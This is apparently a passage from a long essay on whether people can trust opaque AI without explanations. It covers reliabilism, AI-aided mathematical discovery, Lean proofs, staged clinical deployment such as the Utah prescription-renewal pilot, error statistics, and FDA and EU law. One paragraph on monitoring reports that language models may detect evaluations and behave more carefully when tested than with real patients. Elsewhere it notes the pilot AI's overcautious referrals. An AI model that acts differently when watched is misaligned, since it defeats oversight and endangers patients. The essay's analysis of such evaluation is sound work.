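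Durán and Formanek's solution is computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives true results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, but a good cup that a bad machine makes by luck does not. So a few correct results are not enough without some evidence that the process will keep working.

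Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence. The first is verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, together with validation, which checks that its results match measurements. The second is robustness, which means that different models give the same result. For example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and another built around travel between areas. The third is a history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

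Some of this evidence is weaker for neural networks. Verification can show that the software runs as intended, but no accepted equation turns an ECG into a diagnosis of valve disease. Agreement between networks also proves less if they learned from the same data, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. Tests on new patients and a long record of use therefore have to provide most of the support. Durán and Formanek also require reasons to believe that each source of evidence is reliable, and admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. The same problem arises outside AI, for example when someone tests a thermometer against another thermometer.

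*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medicine and argues that doctors can have good reason to believe an AI's results without transparency. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) agrees with some of this but argues that someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. For example, a surgeon might reasonably believe a diagnosis that is 90% certain and still be wrong to operate if a blood test could settle the matter. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

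A high score doesn't always show that a system is reliable, either. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people with no convictions, and reported an AUROC of 0.95. When they shuffled the labels, the network did no better than guessing, which suggests that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for calling anyone a criminal because of their face. In Durán's view, reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and on a community of experts who can accept or reject a result.

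Durán's conclusion about the face network is right, but expert opinion can't be the only test. Rejecting every result that lacks expert support would have meant rejecting Poplin and colleagues' true finding that a retinal photograph reveals a patient's sex. Researchers at any clinic can check the retinal network's answers against the patients' recorded sex, whereas the face network's photographs labelled "criminal" showed people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. Even a perfect match with those labels would not show that criminals have different faces, since the police and courts may treat people differently because of how they look.

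### Understanding the disease or the model

*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject is often a more serious obstacle to learning from it than opacity. If Wu and Zhang had replaced their network with a simple formula based on the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes, everyone could have followed the calculation and still learned nothing about crime. An opaque model can improve understanding of a disease if other research shows that the patterns it uses are connected to that disease.

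Sullivan is right that a readable model can be useless without this connection, but opacity is still a problem when the connection is good. If echocardiograms keep confirming EchoNext's warnings, cardiologists learn that an ordinary ECG contains more information about the valves than they had realised. But a physiologist who wants to know how a narrowed valve changes the heart's electrical activity still has to find out what pattern EchoNext is detecting.

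Where the connection is weak, Sullivan suggests using AI to find research questions instead of to guide treatment directly. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, develops a similar idea from philosophers' distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea (the context of discovery) and why anyone should believe it (the context of justification). Duede argues that an opaque network causes no difficulty in the context of discovery, because the idea will need separate support anyway.

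One of Duede's examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric measurements, such as a volume, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected a connection between the two kinds. Researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then used gradients to find the three measurements that mattered most. From these, the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke their first guess, corrected it, and proved this theorem:

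|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of a knot K, vol(K) and inj(K) are two of its geometric measurements, and c is a fixed number. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. It applies to hyperbolic knots, a large class that includes most of the simpler ones. The proof doesn't use the network or its gradients, so the theorem would be true even if the network had been wrong about every knot and the gradients had been misleading. The mathematicians used the gradients only to decide where to look.

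Duede's other example is the prediction of earthquake aftershocks. The best existing theory predicted where they would occur with an AUROC of 0.583, and a neural network reached 0.85. Researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three of them, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all of the variation in the forecasts. The researchers didn't need to show that the network itself used these quantities, because the test of a revised theory is how well it fits physics and predicts aftershocks. Goodfire's work on DNA fragments follows the same pattern, although its hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease still needs confirmation.

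Duede accepts that opacity remains a problem when the output is itself the finding, as in a medical diagnosis or a predicted protein structure. A good score on data held back from training is not enough to justify such a finding, and Duede thinks that for now only transparency could. This is the main disagreement with Durán, who thinks other evidence of reliability can justify it. Duede's requirement seems too strict when someone can test the output directly. If an echocardiogram shows a narrowed valve, the diagnosis is justified however EchoNext reached it.

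### Results that people can check

A computer-checked proof is the clearest case of a result that people can reasonably rely on without an explanation. In the proof-checking language Lean, a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In December 2026, GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of spaces. The main result is proved in Lean, so mathematicians can rely on it without knowing anything about the model's activations.

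People who rely on a proof checked by the software Lean still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone accidentally added the condition that n must be less than 3, the statement would be trivially true because no value of n would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so there is less to check.

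A computer check can be more dependable than human understanding. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, had a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

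Checking a predicted protein structure is harder. The AI system AlphaFold can predict the folded shapes of many proteins very accurately, even when no similar structure is known. Biologists can test a prediction by growing crystals of the protein and measuring how they scatter X-rays, but this takes much longer than running a program, and some proteins don't form suitable crystals. Researchers therefore test some predictions and rely on the rest. If they test 50 chosen at random from a large collection and 48 are right, then probably between about 86% and 99% of the whole collection is right. This test gives little evidence about types of protein that were not in the collection.

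The next experiment often provides another check. A chemist who designs a drug to fit a protein's predicted structure will find out in the laboratory whether the drug binds. If the prediction was wrong, the chemist may lose months of work, but no patient will have taken the drug.

Doctors can also easily check EchoNext's warnings with an echocardiogram, but this doesn't show which patients it missed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and EchoNext flags 100 people, 35 of whom have it. The scans find the disease in those 35 and rule it out in the other 65. The remaining 15 patients with the disease are among the 900 who never get a scan, so nobody notices that EchoNext missed them. The hospital could estimate the number of missed cases by scanning a random sample of the 900, but the sample would have to be large, because 90 patients would include only one or two missed cases on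 average.

A recommendation to treat one patient with drug A instead of drug B is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the outcomes of both choices in the same person. If she takes A and recovers, she might also have recovered with B, and if she dies, B might have failed too.

If 60 of 100 patients in a trial recover when doctors follow the AI and 50 of 100 recover with ordinary care, the AI's advice probably helps on average. But it might have helped ten patients recover and harmed none, or helped 15 recover and kept five others from recovering. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, and a doctor who has just received a recommendation can't tell whether it would help or harm her patient. A faithful explanation would be especially valuable here because it could show, for example, that the recommendation depended on a kidney test that someone had entered incorrectly.

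### Solving a problem without understanding it

Some people object to relying on AI in mathematics even when its results are certainly correct. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. The declaration appeared a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

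The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified these ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster will damage this process. They also complain that people often rush to announce AI solutions before anyone has identified the new methods or credited earlier work.

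Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that some mathematicians seek understanding as a means of solving problems, while for others it is the reason to solve them. He says he is one of many who don't regard understanding as the main priority, and he doesn't want to call that attitude wrong.

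He does agree that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He found that a similar pattern holds for every power, and this later helped him understand polynomials. Reading that a computer had verified the theorem would not have taught him this.

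In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the meaning of understanding changes. No single mathematician can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and Nguyen expects that mathematicians will likewise interpret AI proofs collectively. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people wrote the original proof of the classification, so somebody once understood each part, while an AI proof may arrive before anyone understands any of it. Still, mathematicians can study every step of a Lean proof in terms that people have defined, which a cardiologist cannot do with EchoNext's weights.

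Medicine's more immediate goal is to help patients, and a patient with a narrowed valve benefits from the diagnosis even if cardiologists never learn what EchoNext detected in her ECG. But not knowing the pattern makes it harder to judge whether EchoNext will stay accurate for later patients. If a new heart drug altered the shape of the ECG, cardiologists who knew the pattern could work out whether the drug was likely to disturb it. Otherwise, they would have to compare EchoNext's results with echocardiograms in patients already taking the drug.

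## How can trust be built in stages without an explanation?

A hospital can give an unexplained AI system a small role first and a larger one only after it has performed well. The usual order is tests on old records from other hospitals, a trial run in which nobody sees the output, use under a doctor's supervision, a randomised trial, and limited permission to act alone. None of these stages requires an explanation. But each stage tests the system with particular patients, equipment and software, and even a large test can miss rare errors.

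### From old records to supervised use

The cheapest stage is to test a model on old records from a hospital that supplied none of its training data, and some systems fail this test. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, offered a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Epic had reported an AUROC (a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

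The next stage is a silent trial, in which the model runs on new patients but doctors don't see its output, as Anna Goldenberg described for the cardiac arrest model. This can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a sepsis model might depend on a blood result that the laboratory usually enters after treatment has begun, but old records may list both under the same date. A silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to the warnings.

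In supervised use, doctors see the system's output and decide what to do, so the hospital can record how often they follow the system, how often they overrule it and how long they take to decide. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the system is right when they have already seen its advice, because the advice influences them. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, cites a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience. The comparison is more informative if doctors record their own decision before they see the system's.

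### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when doctors use the system. The fullest example so far is the trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, a program sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

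| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI met this goal. But the range includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, emphasises a 16% drop in invasive interval cancers, from 89 to 75, which Gommers and colleagues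 report only descriptively.

The higher detection rate is statistically significant, but its benefit to patients is less certain. Based on the published rates, radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it, a difference of about 75 to 80, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others may grow too slowly ever to cause harm. Harmless growths are unlikely to account for the whole increase, though, because it was in invasive cancers and not in those still confined to where they began. Longer follow-up would help show how much patients benefit.

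At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results support using the program alongside radiologists but don't show that it could work alone. Hall identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. The first women joined in April 2021 and the full results appeared in January 2026, by which time a hospital might well be buying a later version. The radiologists also had 44% less to read, according to interim results that ecancer reported. A hospital could reasonably adopt the program on this evidence without knowing what it detects in a mammogram, provided that the hospital's patients and equipment are similar to those in the trial.

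### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system handles 300 cases without a serious error. Its true error rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 cases in a row without an error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible by solving:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Here n is the number of cases and p is the error rate. At any higher rate, a record with no errors would occur less than 5% of the time, so this rate is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The approximation 3/n works well for more than about 30 cases.

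| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

With a serious error rate of 0.1%, a system that handles 100,000 cases a year could make 100 serious errors. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error, more than many hospitals could collect for one condition.

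Small groups of patients are an even harder problem. If 2% of 3,000 patients are pregnant, the record contains only 60 pregnant women. Even if the system made no serious errors with any of them, its true rate of serious errors for pregnant women could still be almost 5%, about 50 times the limit for patients as a whole. Researchers can recruit more pregnant women, but they can't do this for a group that nobody has thought to define.

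The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every serious error. If reviewers catch only half of them, the limit after 300 apparently clean cases rises from 1% to 2%. The cases also have to resemble future ones, so results from 300 routine patients at one clinic are weak evidence about emergencies.

### Calibration and handing over uncertain cases

A hospital can let the system handle the cases it rates with high confidence and pass the rest to a person, which engineers call abstention. How well this works depends on how closely the system's confidence matches its accuracy.

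A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates of disease. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 200 should have the disease. AUROC doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. If a software fault halved every score, the AUROC would not change, but a patient with a 20% risk would appear to have a 10% risk.

Calibration can also fail when a sound model moves to a new hospital. Suppose 20% of patients at the original hospital had the disease, and the model correctly gives a patient there a risk of 50%. At a clinic where only 5% of patients have it, the true risk for a patient with the same findings is about 17%. The clinic can correct for this by subtracting 1.56 from every patient's log-odds, as long as the disease looks the same in both places. Even then, predictions can be right on average but wrong for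 each group of patients. If 667 of the 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 20% are men with a true risk of 25%, and the other 333 are women with a true risk of 10%, the model looks perfectly calibrated overall but underestimates the risk for the men and overestimates it for the women.

Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If it hands over the 200 cases it is least confident about, and those include 30 of the mistakes, it makes 20 mistakes in the remaining 800, and its error rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. Those 20 are harder to catch because the model was confident about them. Shortcuts can cause such mistakes. The COVID-19 networks could be very confident because of a side marker, so handing over uncertain cases would not have caught those errors.

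Conformal prediction is a method of abstention with a mathematical guarantee, and it works with any model, however opaque. Researchers give each of 999 patients with known diagnoses a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. They then find the 950th lowest score, say 0.9. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that would score 0.9 or less, meaning the model gives it a probability of at least 10%. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, the list will include the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time. The hospital can act on a list with one diagnosis and send longer or empty lists to a doctor.

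The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hold even when the list is wrong much more often for a small group, or for cases where the system names only one diagnosis. It also no longer applies if the patient population changes.

Some rules for handing a case to a clinician don't depend on the model's confidence. A company called Legion runs a programme in Utah that renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. A doctor can understand and check these rules even if nobody can explain the model that applies them, although the model still has to recognise suicidal thoughts in what a patient writes.

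### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is also testing whether an AI from Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, performs well enough to be allowed to renew ordinary prescriptions alone. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system checks a prescription database. She then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If the system finds no problem, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

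The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes out |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

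The signed agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 patients in phase two, but press accounts differ, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample. The agreement's initial term was 12 months from late October 2025, and it could be extended once for up to a year.

The company's proposal also cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits. Doctronic's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, so the study is weak evidence about renewals. The company's founders also co-wrote the study.

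The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors thought 31% of the cases sent to a doctor didn't need a doctor's review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the policy office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

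Based on these figures, the AI would approve 720 of every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would accept without more information. In phase three, those 22 patients would normally get their drugs with no doctor involved. Most would probably come to no harm, since a missing laboratory result is often unimportant.

The 97% agreement rate also came from a review process that favored the AI. Only the renewals that the first doctor questioned went to a second doctor, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctors might not have known about it. A stricter test would have an independent doctor interview a sample of patients without seeing the AI's notes.

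The sample is small for the number of drugs. Fierce Healthcare reports that 191 drugs are permitted, so 250 patients average just over one per drug, and 1,250 average between six and seven. After seven cases without a serious error, the serious error rate for one drug could still be as high as 35%. Evidence from similar drugs helps, since the AI asks much the same questions about two blood pressure tablets. But the agreement's list also includes apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and mistakes with these can be dangerous.

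About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The disagreements between the AI and doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

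The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, because doctors were still checking every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. The agreement lists what the company has to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score. So officials have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results, when it is easier to find a reason to continue.

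Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had earlier criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. She also pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, as Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports. Some of this has changed, according to slides from the State of Utah, which list outside validation of the company's data, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug.

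Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, which suggests that the stages have held it back to some extent. But in October 2026 the state extended the approach to other tasks, adding three pilots for first prescriptions of acne treatments, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review. Choosing a first treatment requires a diagnosis, and a good record on renewals is little evidence that an AI can diagnose. The state did announce outside evaluators along with the new pilots, which it had not done for Doctronic at the start.

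### Monitoring and rules for withdrawal

Once a system acts alone, reviewers see only a sample of its decisions. Suppose Doctronic reaches phase three and renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, and then a fault raises its rate of serious errors to 1%. If doctors review 5% of the renewals, they have a 39% chance of seeing at least one serious error in the first month. If they review 10%, the chance is 63%.

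A hospital or regulator can decide in advance what would end the trial. For example, it might suspend a system after two serious errors in 500 reviewed cases. If the true error rate is 1%, this rule would suspend the system 96% of the time. If the rate is an acceptable 0.1%, it would suspend the system by mistake 9% of the time. But at 50 to 100 reviews a month, 500 reviews take five to ten months, during which a system with a 1% error rate would make 50 to 100 serious errors. Reviewing more cases involving high-risk drugs and investigating every complaint from a pharmacist would help. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, but it has no fixed point at which it must act.

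A long record also loses value when the patients, the equipment or the software change. A clinic that buys a new mammography machine could rerun part of the silent trial on images from that machine before it relies on the results. A software update needs a similar check that compares the old and new versions on the same patients.

Language models raise a further difficulty because some of them detect that they are being tested without mentioning it in the text they produce. An ECG network has no apparent way to tell a test from ordinary use, but a general model might behave more carefully in an evaluation than with real patients. More test cases would not solve this, since the model could recognise those too. Reviewing a random sample of real decisions afterwards gives better evidence because the model can't predict which ones a doctor will check. Utah's third phase has this advantage over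 a conventional exam, but it still can't show how the model would behave in a situation that has never come up.

### American rules on decision support and updates

In the United States, whether a doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation affects whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. Under a law from 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device. It has to meet four conditions, which the FDA interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026:

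- It doesn't analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical knowledge such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

EchoNext fails the first condition because it analyses an ECG, and even a perfect explanation would not change that. The fourth condition matters more for models that use patient records. A checklist that adds points for age and blood pressure can meet it easily. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic, the data behind it and its test results in plain language. The developer of an opaque model could supply much of this, but a doctor who can't get from the patient's findings to the recommendation would probably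 still have to rely primarily on the software. The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version on a different point. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

A model that fails these conditions isn't banned, but the FDA can treat it as a device. The developer then has to show that it is safe and effective for its intended use. This requires evidence of performance, which the developer can provide even if the model's recommendations can't be explained in words.

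Developers can also submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, which describes planned updates to the software, how the developer will test each one and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow retraining on new ECGs only if the AUROC doesn't fall in any of six age groups. This extends staged trust to later versions of the software, but it can protect only the groups that the plan names.

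State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic's pilot and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### European duties to explain

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes much medical AI. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to state its accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires oversight by people who understand those limits, know the danger of over-reliance, and can override or stop the system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to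 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only the uses listed in one annex of the Act, although Ankolekar describes it as a duty for high-risk systems in general. The list includes sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who is eligible for public health services, but it does not include diagnostic programs that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

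The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's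 right to the information.

This right normally applies only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. Ankolekar points out that a doctor's involvement, which is meant to protect patients, can therefore remove their claim to an explanation. But the Court had already held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a patient might have a claim if her doctor nearly always follows an AI's score, though it is uncertain how courts would treat a medical score.

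### Can an untranslatable model comply?

A model that cannot be explained in words can probably meet the AI Act's transparency and oversight requirements if courts read them as rules about safe use. EchoNext's developers could state what a score of 30% means, how accurate it is in different patient groups and when a doctor should ignore it. The doctor could then interpret the score without knowing which part of the ECG produced it. If a court decided that interpreting an output means understanding how the model reached it, EchoNext would not meet the requirements. Article 86 is easier to satisfy, because a hospital can explain what part the score played in a decision without putting the model's activations into words.

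The ruling in C-203/22 is more demanding, but its suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result suits opaque models well. If a program rejects a patient for a treatment, the hospital can change her age or kidney function in the input and run it again. If a better kidney result changes the decision, the hospital can tell her that she would have qualified with one. SHAP scores can't reliably provide this information. The method works only for inputs that mean something to the patient. If the decision depended on an unnamed pattern in her ECG, it would not help her to hear that a slightly different pattern would have changed the result.

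The Court asked for the procedure and principles actually applied. A hospital could have a language model write a readable explanation instead, but a plausible text that misdescribed the calculation would not meet that standard, and the patient would have no easy way to tell.
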